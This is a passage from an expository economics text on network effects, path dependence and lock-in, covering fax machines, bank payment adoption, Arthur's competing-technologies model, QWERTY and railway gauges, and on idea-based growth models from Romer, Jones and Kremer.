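|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 8,500 | 15,000 | 33,000 | 81,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.015 | 0.365 | 8,600 | 15,500 | 37,000 | 127,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.353 | 8,700 | 15,800 | 40,000 | 224,000 |

After three years, the totals differ by about 5 per cent although the ceilings differ tenfold, and strong Christmas sales could hide a gap that small. After five years, the product with the lowest ceiling has clearly fallen behind, but by then it is only about a year from its peak. The other two are still within 9 per cent of each other.

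A forecaster therefore needs information from outside the sales curve, such as the time between a product's development and its launch. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that products with a longer delay tended to have a lower p and a later peak, and that including the delay significantly improved early forecasts. The ceiling may also move while the forecaster is estimating it, as it does in Rohlfs's model whenever the price changes.

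### Fax machines and electronic payments

In the early 1980s a fax machine cost more than $2,000 in the United States, and in 1983 fewer than a million were in use. The average price dropped to about $500 by 1985 and $250 by 1987. Demand more than doubled in 1987 and again in 1988. Economides and Himmelberg suspected a network effect because the steepest price falls came well before the surge in demand.

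But falling prices can also delay purchases. In their model, buying now rather than waiting costs the interest on the price plus the expected fall in price. At their discount rate of 20 per cent a year, owning a $1,000 machine whose price is falling by $300 a year costs $500 a year. Once the price is $400 and falling by $50 a year, owning the machine costs only $130 a year. Sales might therefore surge when prices stop falling quickly, even without a network effect.

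Economides and Himmelberg allowed for this by using the cost of buying now in place of the price. They used surveys of American incomes to represent differences in how much people would value a fax machine, and estimated how demand varied with that cost and with the number of machines already in use. Their estimates imply that a machine's value rises in proportion to the number in use raised to a power between 3.6 and 6.2. Doubling the number of machines would then make each one 12 to 74 times as valuable, compared with twice as valuable under Metcalfe's law.

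They found these estimates "somewhat troubling", and a variant of the model brought the power down to 2.5, still a nearly sixfold increase. The estimates rest on only 14 or 15 yearly observations. Adding a time trend made little difference, but with so few years, the estimated effect of the number of machines may come from other things that improved over the same period, such as the quality of the machines. The study is good evidence that price and income alone fit the boom poorly, but it gives only a weak indication of the size of the network effect.

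Economides and Himmelberg assumed a maximum of 20 million fax machines, compared with their estimate of 7.6 million in 1992. They got the same results with larger and smaller maximums, so their data seem to contain little information about where the market would stop growing.

*Network Externalities and Technology Adoption* (Gowrisankaran and Stavins, 2002) lists the fax study among those in which it is hard to separate network effects from falling prices. Its own data are much richer, covering about 11,000 American banks over eleven quarters from 1995 to 1997. It examines the banks' adoption of the automated clearing house, an electronic system for payments such as wages and mortgage instalments. Both banks in a transaction need the system, so each bank that adopts it makes it more useful to the others.

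The Federal Reserve, which handled about 75% of these payments, set its prices without regard to local demand. Gowrisankaran and Stavins could therefore control for changes in price and technology by comparing banks within the same quarter, and for lasting differences in local tastes by comparing each bank with itself over time. Banks still tended to adopt when their neighbours did. This could be a network effect, but a large local employer that began paying wages electronically might also push several banks to adopt at once.

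Another method used the size of neighbouring banks. A large bank can spread the fixed cost of software and training over more customers, so it has a reason to adopt whatever its neighbours do. Gowrisankaran and Stavins found that banks were more likely to adopt when their neighbours were large enough to be likely adopters themselves.

Gowrisankaran and Stavins's most convincing comparison used small branches of large banks. A large bank adopted the system for all of its branches or for none, and was unlikely to change its national policy because of one small bank near a minor branch. They looked at local banks whose only neighbours were branches with less than 5 per cent of their parent bank's deposits. When the parent banks' decisions raised adoption among these neighbours, weighted by deposits, by 10 percentage points, a typical local bank was 4.4 points more likely to adopt. Some local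 banks may have adopted just to avoid losing customers to a branch that offered electronic payments, and this comparison alone can't separate that motive from a network effect.

An effect of this size amplifies adoption but doesn't make it take off by itself. If every bank responded the same way, an initial rise of 10 points would lead to a further 4.4, then 1.9 and so on, for a total of about 18. Adoption takes off by itself only where each extra point brings in more than one further point. In the Rohlfs example, an extra point brings in about four at the critical mass and a quarter of a point at the ceiling. The banks' response of 0.44 is more like that of a network near a stable resting point than that of a network taking off.

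### What can raise a ceiling

Lower prices raise the ceiling on adoption, so the ceiling depends on who sets the price. If the service in the Rohlfs example cost nothing to supply, competition would drive the price to zero, and everyone could join. A monopolist would maximise its revenue, n × n(1 − n), by charging 0.22, which would limit the network to two thirds of the population. Economides and Himmelberg prove more generally that a monopolist that charges everyone the same price supports a smaller network than competing sellers would, even if it can influence what buyers expect.

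Competition may still leave a network too small, because people deciding whether to join don't count the benefit to everyone else. Gowrisankaran and Stavins calculated that in simplified networks of two or more banks, even the best equilibrium had adoption 20 percentage points below the ideal level. This is an argument for promoting a network or pricing it below cost. The argument doesn't apply if people just prefer cash and cheques, and we can't tell from low adoption alone which is the case.

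Making networks compatible can raise the ceiling without a price cut. Suppose two towns of 100,000 people each have their own telephone network. The price is 0.16 and tastes are as in the Rohlfs example. One network has 80,000 subscribers and the other never got started. If the two connect, and people value contacts in both towns equally, everyone has twice as many potential contacts, so the network effect is twice as strong. The critical mass is then 9 per cent of the combined population, and the existing subscribers already make up 40 per cent, so the joint network grows to about 182,000. Two separate networks would have had 160,000 subscribers in total if both had reached their ceilings.

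Katz and Shapiro prove that total sales are higher when all products are compatible than under any other arrangement in their model. Suppose that two firms have no costs, that the most eager buyer would pay $1 for the product alone, and that each one-cent price cut attracts another 10,000 buyers. Suppose also that a network of y million users adds y/(1 + y) dollars to what each person will pay. If the products are incompatible and the firms share the market equally, each firm sells 434,000 units at 43 cents. If the products are compatible, each firm sells 500,000 units at 50 cents. Buyers gain overall despite the higher price, because each can reach a million users instead of 434,000.

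Both firms gain here because they start out equal. A firm with a much larger network may do better by keeping its product incompatible. Katz and Shapiro find that such firms tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. A small firm can sometimes make its product compatible without the larger firm's help by building an adapter. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. Which of two incompatible products wins may depend on chance.

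New uses can raise a ceiling too, but the effect depends on whether they involve other users. A use that works without anyone else, such as making photocopies on a fax machine, has the same effect as a price cut. If such a use is worth 0.04 to everyone in the Rohlfs example, the critical mass falls from 20 to 14 per cent and the ceiling rises from 80 to 86. If it is worth more than the price of 0.16, everyone joins and there is no critical mass. A new reason to contact other subscribers strengthens the network effect, so it adds little value while the network has few subscribers.

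## Chance, history and lock-in

Suppose cars arrive on an island with no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers choose more or less at random at first, but once one side gets ahead, joining the majority is much safer, and soon everyone keeps to that side. The side may depend on something as minor as a dog running into the road. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, used this example to introduce a model of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the alternatives. The process can end in lock-in, where no individual user gains from switching, even if all would gain from switching together. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years, as Arthur recounts in *Increasing Returns*, before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

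### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each person picks whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keeps it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. The return on each technology rises as more people adopt it, because experience leads to better designs. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can promote it with a low price. An observer knows all of this but not the order in which the two types will arrive.

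Suppose that each type would get $1,000 from its favourite and $550 from the other technology if nobody had adopted either, and that each earlier adopter adds $100. When A leads by 4, an S-type still does better with B, because A's extra $400 doesn't make up for a natural preference of $450. When A leads by 5, the S-type chooses A. So does everyone afterwards, and the lead can only widen. In general, an S-type switches when

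nA − nB > g/s

where nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, g is the S-type's natural preference for B in dollars, and s is the amount that each earlier adopter adds. Here g/s is 4.5.

Until somebody switches, A's lead goes up by one when an R-type arrives and down by one when an S-type does. The lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings from betting on a fair coin, between barriers at +5 and −5. Mathematicians call these barriers absorbing because a walk that reaches one never comes back.

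Write T(d) for the average number of further adopters before lock-in when the lead is d. One more person arrives and the lead then moves either way, so

T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1)

T is zero at both barriers, and the solution is T(d) = 25 − d². A market that starts level (d = 0) therefore locks in after 25 adopters on average. The timing varies a lot, since one market in 16 locks in after the first five adopters and about one in ten is still open after 50.

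A's chance of winning is (5 + d)/10, so the first adopter alone moves it from 50 per cent to either 60 or 40 per cent. Chance matters even when most people have the same taste. If 60 per cent of arrivals are R-types, a formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A an 88 per cent chance of taking the whole market and the minority's favourite a 12 per cent chance.

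Lock-in disappears if popularity makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites. Once the gap is wide enough, both types of adopter choose whichever technology is behind. This keeps the lead within fixed limits, and each technology ends up with half the market. If popularity makes no difference, R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. The lead then has no fixed limit, but after 10,000 adopters it is typically only about 100, so the shares again approach one half.

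### The four properties

Arthur claims that choice under increasing returns has four properties: the outcome may be inefficient, it may not respond to small changes in policy, an observer cannot predict it, and small early events do not average out.

An inefficient outcome doesn't require chance. The published version of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) includes an example in which everyone has the same tastes, which the economic historian Puffert reproduces in a 2008 encyclopedia article. Technology A yields 10 units plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B yields 4 units plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first person chooses A, which makes A even better for the second, and nobody ever tries B. The first hundred adopters get 1,495 units in total from A, but would have got 1,885 from B.

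The same example shows why small policy changes may fail. At the start, a government that wanted B to succeed could pay the first adopter 6 units to choose it, the next 5.7, and so on. It would spend about 63 units before B could attract people without subsidy. After 90 people have adopted A, the same policy would cost about 380 units, and a smaller programme would leave B unable to grow without further payments. Arthur adds that a government would find it hard to keep both technologies in use, because a small subsidy would not help the one that is behind and a large one may drive out the leader.

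Arthur calls a market predictable if an observer's forecast of the market shares becomes ever more accurate as the market grows. In the example with R-types and S-types, an observer who knows every payoff can still say only that each technology has an even chance of winning the market. Small events average out if almost any order of arrivals leads to the same shares. They don't average out with increasing returns, where five R-types followed by five S-types give the market to A, but the reverse order gives it to B.

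Adopters in this model don't need to guess what later adopters will do. Letting them guess doesn't remove the problem, and according to Arthur's 1989 article, rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse.

### Pólya urns and bounded returns

Mathematicians study this kind of process with urns. A simple Pólya urn starts with one black ball and one white. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Black's share of the urn eventually settles somewhere between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely. History matters, although neither colour drives out the other. The early draws matter most, since the first added ball changes black's share by 17 percentage points and the thousandth by less than 0.1.

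In the general form, the probability that the next ball is black can be any function f(x) of black's current share x. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) credits three groups with discovering it independently between 1980 and 1983, one of which included Arthur. The share tends to rise where f(x) is above x and to fall where it is below. Suppose that

f(x) = x²/(x² + (1 − x)²)

When 60 per cent of the balls in the urn are black, the next ball added is black with a probability of 69 per cent, so black's share tends to grow, and one colour ends up with almost all the balls. If the probability of adding a black ball is instead f(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x, where x is black's share, it is only 55 per cent when black's share is 60 per cent, and the share drifts back to one half.

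Increasing returns don't always produce a single winner. Arthur notes that if learning runs out, so that the payoffs to both technologies level off, returns become roughly constant and the two can share the market. In the dollar example, if a technology stops improving after its fourth adopter, popularity can add at most $400. That never outweighs a preference of $450, so nobody switches and lock-in is impossible. If improvement stops after the twentieth adopter, lock-in is still likely, because one technology usually gets 5 ahead before both have finished improving. In about 21 per cent of markets, neither gets that far ahead in time, and the two coexist for good.

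Returns may be too weak to guarantee lock-in even if they grow without limit. If each user's benefit rises with the logarithm of the number of users, as under the n log n law, people's choices depend on the ratio of the two networks' sizes rather than the difference. Suppose that S-types switch when A is twice as large as B. Among 9 adopters, this requires a lead of 3, which easily happens by chance. Among 900, it requires a lead of 300, when the typical lead from random arrivals is about 30. A market that gets through its early period without tipping will therefore probably stay divided.

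Lasting differences between users can keep a market divided too. Two machines for spinning cotton, the ring and the mule, shared the industry until the 1920s. The ring worked well with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the mule was less efficient but could handle a wider range. Arthur attributes the division to manufacturers having access to different qualities of cotton.

### The QWERTY keyboard

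Whether real markets lock in to poor technologies is an empirical question, and most of the debate has been about the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early machine tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and in 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons acquired the manufacturing rights. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival machines with no typebars to jam were appearing. Some of these used the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

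David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its pioneers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was useful to an office only if typists knew its layout, so each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY. Building a machine with a different keyboard was also becoming cheap, while retraining a typist remained expensive, so manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists.

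He concluded that competition had led the industry to standardise on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a rival keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

That figure is hard to reconcile with David's explanation that employers didn't retrain their staff because typists could take the skill to another firm. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would lose money only on typists who left within two weeks. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the figure in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 per cent. Donald Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, puts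 it at about 10 per cent. If retraining takes a month of work, a gain of 5 per cent would need 20 months to make up the lost time, and many firms could reasonably decide not to retrain their typists.

Liebowitz and Margolis were less convincing about how QWERTY won in the first place. They pointed out that typewriter sellers could have taught typists other keyboards, but gave no evidence that sellers did this in the early years. David showed that independent schools and manuals taught QWERTY. Puffert thinks the early history depends largely on which kind of teaching was more common, which neither side has established.

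More recent work strengthens the case that QWERTY won on merit. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, explain that neighbouring typebars on Sholes's machine were the most likely to jam, so a good layout would put letters that seldom occur together on neighbouring bars. In the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, successive letters would fall on neighbouring bars only 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout and even more often with an alphabetical one.

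This is good evidence that QWERTY suited its first machine. Galbraith and Kay also argue, on weaker evidence, that Sholes and his partner kept the principle as a trade secret. They examined about 600 letters and other documents, found only a few minor references to keyboard design, and interpret the lack of discussion as secrecy. A good reason for the original choice also doesn't explain why the layout outlived the jamming problem. A temporary engineering constraint that still determines what people use a century later is an example of path dependence, even if the first choice was not accidental.

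### Does history matter, and does it do harm?

The keyboard dispute mixes the claim that early events determined the outcome with the claim that the outcome was an avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis separate these claims in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) by defining three degrees of path dependence. They illustrate the degrees with hypothetical versions of the contest between the VHS and Betamax video recorders, which VHS won.

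| Degree | What it claims | Hypothetical version of the video contest |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects but does no harm | The formats were equally good |
| Second | The choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time | Betamax later proved better |
| Third | A better and feasible alternative was known, or people could have discovered it, but they didn't get it | Most buyers preferred Betamax without realising that others did too |

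They argue that only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and that it should be rare because someone who foresees a better outcome can profit from bringing it about. In the example where B would have paid more in the long run, a firm that owned B could sell it below cost to the first 20 adopters, lose about 63 units, and recover the money from later customers. Arthur rules this out in his model by assuming that nobody owns either technology.

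Liebowitz and Margolis also count the cost of organising a switch. If persuading everyone to change would cost more than the change is worth, they don't call the existing outcome inefficient.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, regards much of the sceptics' argument as circular. The historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David answered that what is profitable for one firm, given everyone else's past choices, may differ from what is best for everyone. He also asked why only his side should have to measure the loss, when the sceptics hadn't shown that markets come close to the best possible result.

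David argues that showing path dependence requires evidence that several stable outcomes were possible, and that the people whose actions selected one of them weren't aiming at the consequences we now care about. Showing that a market failed also requires evidence that the feedback stopped prices from guiding people towards the best outcome. His logic is sound, but arguing about who bears the burden of proof doesn't show that the world should have switched to Dvorak. There is a fairly good case that QWERTY shows history mattering, but a poor one that it caused a large loss that could be remedied.

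Puffert replies to Liebowitz and Margolis that path dependence is most interesting when foresight is poor. People may choose an option because they wrongly expect it to remain better, and by the time they learn of their mistake, switching may cost too much. History can also determine who profits, even if customers would have done equally well with another winner.

The contest between VHS and Betamax shows why deliberate strategy doesn't rule out path dependence. Sony's early Betamax cassettes were too short to hold an American football game, and JVC recruited several large manufacturers to support VHS. These choices helped VHS take the lead. Distributors then backed it partly because they saw others doing so, and rental shops later stocked more films for the format with more users. Liebowitz and Margolis attribute VHS's victory to its longer playing time, and present substantial evidence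 that Betamax was not the better format for consumers. VHS may therefore have been a good format, even though its early lead helped it win.

### Railway gauges and coal wagons

Railway gauges provide clearer evidence that history matters. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. George Stephenson knew this gauge from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for others. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Later lines usually adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers would have preferred another.

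Many railway engineers today would choose a broader gauge if they could start again, but they don't think the gain is worth the cost of conversion. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's definitions, this is at most second-degree path dependence.

The larger loss has come from having several gauges. North America had six in widespread use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina still have three each. Early builders expected mainly local traffic and didn't foresee how valuable it would be to run trains between regions. Opinion about the best gauge also changed as locomotives improved, so regions that built their first lines at different times often chose differently. Puffert blames most of the inefficiency of having several gauges on the builders' lack of foresight rather than on a failure of markets.

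The case of British coal wagons is closer to an avoidable mistake. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in small, outdated wagons, most of which belonged to collieries and other private owners. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that larger wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment. But the railways' own return was too low to justify the change, because they would have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons, and regulations required them either to carry the old ones at set rates or to compensate the owners. The wagons were replaced soon after the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways.

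Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. Whether the case counts as third-degree path dependence depends on what it would have cost to change the regulations earlier, which Scott didn't estimate. The case does show that a costly outcome can last for decades even when everyone involved behaves sensibly.

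### Evidence from cities and airports

Histories of a single technology can't show what would have happened after a different start. Studies of location come closer, because a place sometimes loses its original advantage, or a war changes the starting point.

In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) studied places in the United States where boatmen once had to carry cargo around rapids. Many lie on the fall line, where rivers drop towards the Atlantic coastal plain. These places attracted trade, and later mills that used the falling water, but both advantages became obsolete long ago. Bleakley and Lin compared the points where rivers cross the fall line with other places along the same rivers and the fall line. The old portage sites still have denser populations, and they have not faded since losing their original purpose. This is strong evidence that a temporary advantage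 can have lasting effects, though it doesn't show that the population would be better off elsewhere.

Before the Second World War, Berlin had Germany's leading airport. After the country was divided, Frankfurt became West Germany's main air hub, and Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011), in *History and Industry Location*, found that the hub did not move back to Berlin after reunification in 1990. They also concluded that any advantage of Frankfurt's location was small compared with the cost of creating a new hub. Runways and terminals are expensive and last a long time, so part of this persistence comes from past investment rather than from airlines' wish to be where other airlines are.

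*Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) gives contrary evidence from Japan. Allied bombing of 66 cities destroyed almost half of their buildings, and some cities lost as much as half of their population. Most had returned to their earlier relative size within about 15 years. If city sizes depended mainly on accumulated history, one might expect the worst-hit cities to have fallen permanently behind. Their recovery suggests that lasting features of a location, such as harbours and flat land, matter a great deal.

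But a network that has settled at a stable size also recovers from any shock that doesn't push it below its critical mass. After the bombing, survivors knew where their city had been, many still had land or relatives there, and they could expect others to return. The cities' recovery therefore shows that city sizes are very resilient, but not that each site has only one possible size. Germany's division lasted about forty years, long enough for airlines to build up their operations around Frankfurt.

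### How lock-in ends

Adapters can end lock-in. With a perfect adapter, R-types and S-types could each use their favourite technology without losing any of the benefits of contact with the other group. But an adapter doesn't transfer production experience, so the technology with fewer past adopters may still be less developed. Users may also still have to learn new skills. The Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, but the typist still had to learn the new layout.

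Multi-homing, or using several competing services at once, removes the need to choose between them. Someone who can keep A for its large network will add B whenever B's extra benefits outweigh the money and effort it requires, even if B couldn't replace everything A provides. Multi-homing is easy when a second service is inexpensive and simple to learn, and much harder for a railway company that would have to lay another set of rails.

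A large enough improvement can also end lock-in, but the size required depends on how far behind the improved technology is. In the dollar example, when A has just reached a lead of 5, an improvement to B worth slightly more than $50 wins back the S-types. A hundred adopters later, the improvement must be worth more than $10,050. If both technologies stop gaining value from adoption after their twentieth adopter, an improvement worth more than $1,550 is always enough. Saturation therefore makes an established technology easier to displace, because its advantage in value stops growing even as its lead in users grows.

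Some disruptions to lock-in come from outside the market. Farmers may be locked into chemical pest control because pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields kills the predatory insects that the alternative relies on. Puffert reports that new pests and growing resistance to pesticides have sometimes disrupted this kind of lock-in.

Users can also switch together. Suppose that payoffs depend on current users, with A giving each person 10 units plus 0.1 per other user and B giving 4 plus 0.3. If 91 people use A, each gets 19 units. Anyone who moves to B alone gets 4, but if they all move, each gets 31. The move is worthwhile if it costs less than 12 units per person and somebody can organise it. North American railways coordinated a change of gauge fairly quickly once demand for long-distance traffic grew, because companies merged into larger systems and the independent ones cooperated. Spain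 also had a growing reason to change its gauge as its economy became more closely tied to the rest of Europe, but an estimated cost of $5 billion ruled out conversion.

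## Knowledge, population and cities

Knowledge is a stock that people can share. Any railway in the world can copy a better method of laying track for almost nothing, whereas changing Spain's railway gauge would cost billions. The stock grows through research, which draws on earlier knowledge. The speed of this loop depends on how many people do research, how hard the next discovery is compared with the last, and how much researchers learn from one another.

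### Non-rivalry

Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) calls a good non-rival if one person's use of it does not limit anyone else's. A design for a disk drive is non-rival, since any number of factories can work from it at once. The ability to add is rival, because the person who has it can be in only one place at a time, and training a second person costs as much as training the first. A non-rival good can still be excludable, meaning its owner can use the law or encryption to keep others from using it. Without some exclusion, firms would have little reason to pay for research.

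In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design in both factories. Suppose 20,000 hours of design work would have produced a 30-megabyte drive that is no harder to make. Doubling every input would then give 200,000 drives of 30 megabytes a year, three times the original total storage.

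More generally, suppose output depends on the stock of ideas, A, and all the rival inputs together, X. Doubling X alone doubles output, because the firm can build a second copy of everything it has. If more ideas raise output, doubling both A and X must therefore more than double it. If output is A times X, for example, it quadruples. These are increasing returns in the strict sense, and they don't require a network effect.

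Non-rivalry also affects prices. A firm that sold each drive for the cost of making one more would recover what it spent on its factory and workers, but not what it spent on the design. Romer's model therefore lets firms charge more than this cost, and a larger market makes research more profitable. In his model, the relevant measure of size is human capital, meaning education and training, and he concludes that a large population isn't enough to produce growth.

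### Jones's equation

Increasing returns in output don't determine how fast the stock of ideas grows. For that, economists often use an equation that comes from the work of Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δL^λA^φ

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. Recent models of AI research start from the same equation.

The exponent λ measures how much faster research progresses when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers. A value below 1 usually represents duplication, as when two laboratories race to make the same discovery. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the common name for this, the stepping-on-toes effect.

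The exponent φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 0, past discoveries neither help nor hinder, and a fixed team adds the same amount every year. If φ is above 0, old ideas make new ones easier to find, as the microscope did in biology. If φ is below 0, the easy discoveries have already been made, and the team adds less each year. With the number of researchers held constant, φ is the feedback strength of knowledge. Economists who say that ideas are getting harder to find usually mean that φ is below 1, but old ideas still help when φ is between 0 and 1.

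To find the steady growth rate, divide both sides of the equation by A:

(dA/dt)/A = δL^λA^(φ−1)

Let the number of researchers grow at rate n and the stock of ideas at rate g. Then L^λ grows at λn, while A^(φ−1) shrinks at (1 − φ)g if φ is below 1. The growth rate of ideas stays constant only if the two cancel, so

g = λn/(1 − φ)

With λ = 0.75, φ = 0.5 and 2 per cent more researchers each year, the stock of ideas grows at a steady 3 per cent a year. If it grows faster than that, the growing stock of ideas lowers the growth rate by more than the additional researchers raise it, so growth slows. If the stock grows more slowly than 3 per cent, growth picks up. When the number of researchers stops rising, the percentage growth rate falls gradually towards zero, although discoveries continue.

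In this example, doubling the number of researchers once raises the growth rate by 68 per cent at first, but the increase fades. In the long run, the stock of ideas is 2.8 times what it would otherwise have been but grows no faster. In Romer's model, where λ and φ are both 1, doubling research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. *Growth* (Jones, 1998) sorts models of this kind by whether population size affects the long-run growth rate or only the long-run level of income.

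Evidence can help decide which version is right. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development has grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but economic growth has not sped up. Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that models like Romer's were inconsistent with such evidence from industrialised countries, and proposed a version in which long-run growth depends on population growth.

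### When population grows with technology

For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more people, some of whom became inventors. Suppose that the number of inventors is proportional to the level of technology, so that L = cA for some constant c. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δc^λA^(λ+φ)

The exponents add. Growth accelerates if λ + φ exceeds 1, even though φ alone may be well below it. If both are 1, the feedback strength is 2. With A starting at 1 and growing by 1 per cent a year,

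dA/dt = 0.01A² and A = 100/(100 − t)

A reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after another 25 and 8 after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 years.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived a loop like this from the way a farming economy uses land. Output in his model is Ap^αT^(1−α), where A is the level of technology, p is population and T is the fixed supply of land. Following Malthus, he assumes that population rises when income per person is above a certain level and falls when it is below. Income therefore stays at that level, and population settles in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). If land's share, 1 − α, is one third, population is proportional to A³, so doubling A multiplies the population by eight.

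The feedback strength is then φ + λ/(1 − α), or φ + 3λ with this share of land. Population rises more than proportionally with technology, so Kremer's loop accelerates more easily than it would if the feedback strength were λ + φ. In his simplest version, λ and φ are both 1, and the growth rate of population is proportional to its size.

His main test uses estimates of world population going back a million years. The table gives some of them, with the yearly growth rate over the following period. The last column is that rate divided by population, which would be constant if the simplest version were exactly right.

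| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

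Across all 37 periods, each extra billion people is associated with a growth rate about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates.

Technology might instead have accelerated by itself, with population following. Kremer shows that a model with λ = 0 and φ of about 4 would produce the same population history. In that model, however, doubling the level of technology makes its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate. This is a good argument against a constant φ of 4. Kremer admits that φ could have been high until recently and then fallen, though he finds this implausible.

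### How good is the evidence?

The fit is much worse in early history than the regression suggests. At 0.52 per cent per billion people, the population of 7 million in 4000 BC should have grown by about 0.004 per cent a year, but the table shows it growing nearly 20 times as fast. This error barely affects the regression because it is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Kremer defends the method by saying that regressions weigh errors by their absolute size. That is true, but it means that recent centuries largely determine the result.

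Population grew by an average of 0.073 per cent a year between AD 1 and 1600, about the same rate as after 4000 BC, although there were at least 24 times as many people. One could equally well describe the figures as a jump in growth after the spread of farming, a long period with no clear trend, and another jump around the industrial revolution. Kremer tests for such breaks and finds one at 200 BC or at 1800 with some choices of sample and weighting, but not with others.

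The estimates are also shaky. Those before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, since there were no censuses. One common method multiplies the inhabited area by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. This produces slow growth simply because people spread to new continents, which a change of climate could have caused without any new technology. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source, an atlas by McEvedy and Jones, gives 7 million people, while another source he uses as a check gives 86.5 million. He finds a similar relationship with both, which is reassuring about the last few centuries but is little evidence about the early ones.

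Kremer points out that random mistakes would tend to hide the pattern. If an estimate is too low, growth afterwards looks too fast, so small populations would seem to grow quickly. Mistakes from a shared method or source are harder to dismiss, and two other long series are not independent checks on his data. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years before 1500 draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones. The economist Brad DeLong's series uses Kremer's own population figures.

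Kremer's second test doesn't depend on early growth rates. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from each other. A region with more land could support more people, so it should have had more inventors and faster progress. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Their levels of technology followed the same order. Tasmania, the smallest of the four, lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Kremer puts the chance of this order arising by accident at 1 in 24.

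The comparison covers only four regions, which also differed in climate, soil and the plants and animals that people could domesticate. When Kremer fits the simple model to the Old World, it predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the estimate. The ranking is evidence that population affects technology, but it gives little idea of how large the effect is.

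### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In 1960 the engineers Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to world population and calculated, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

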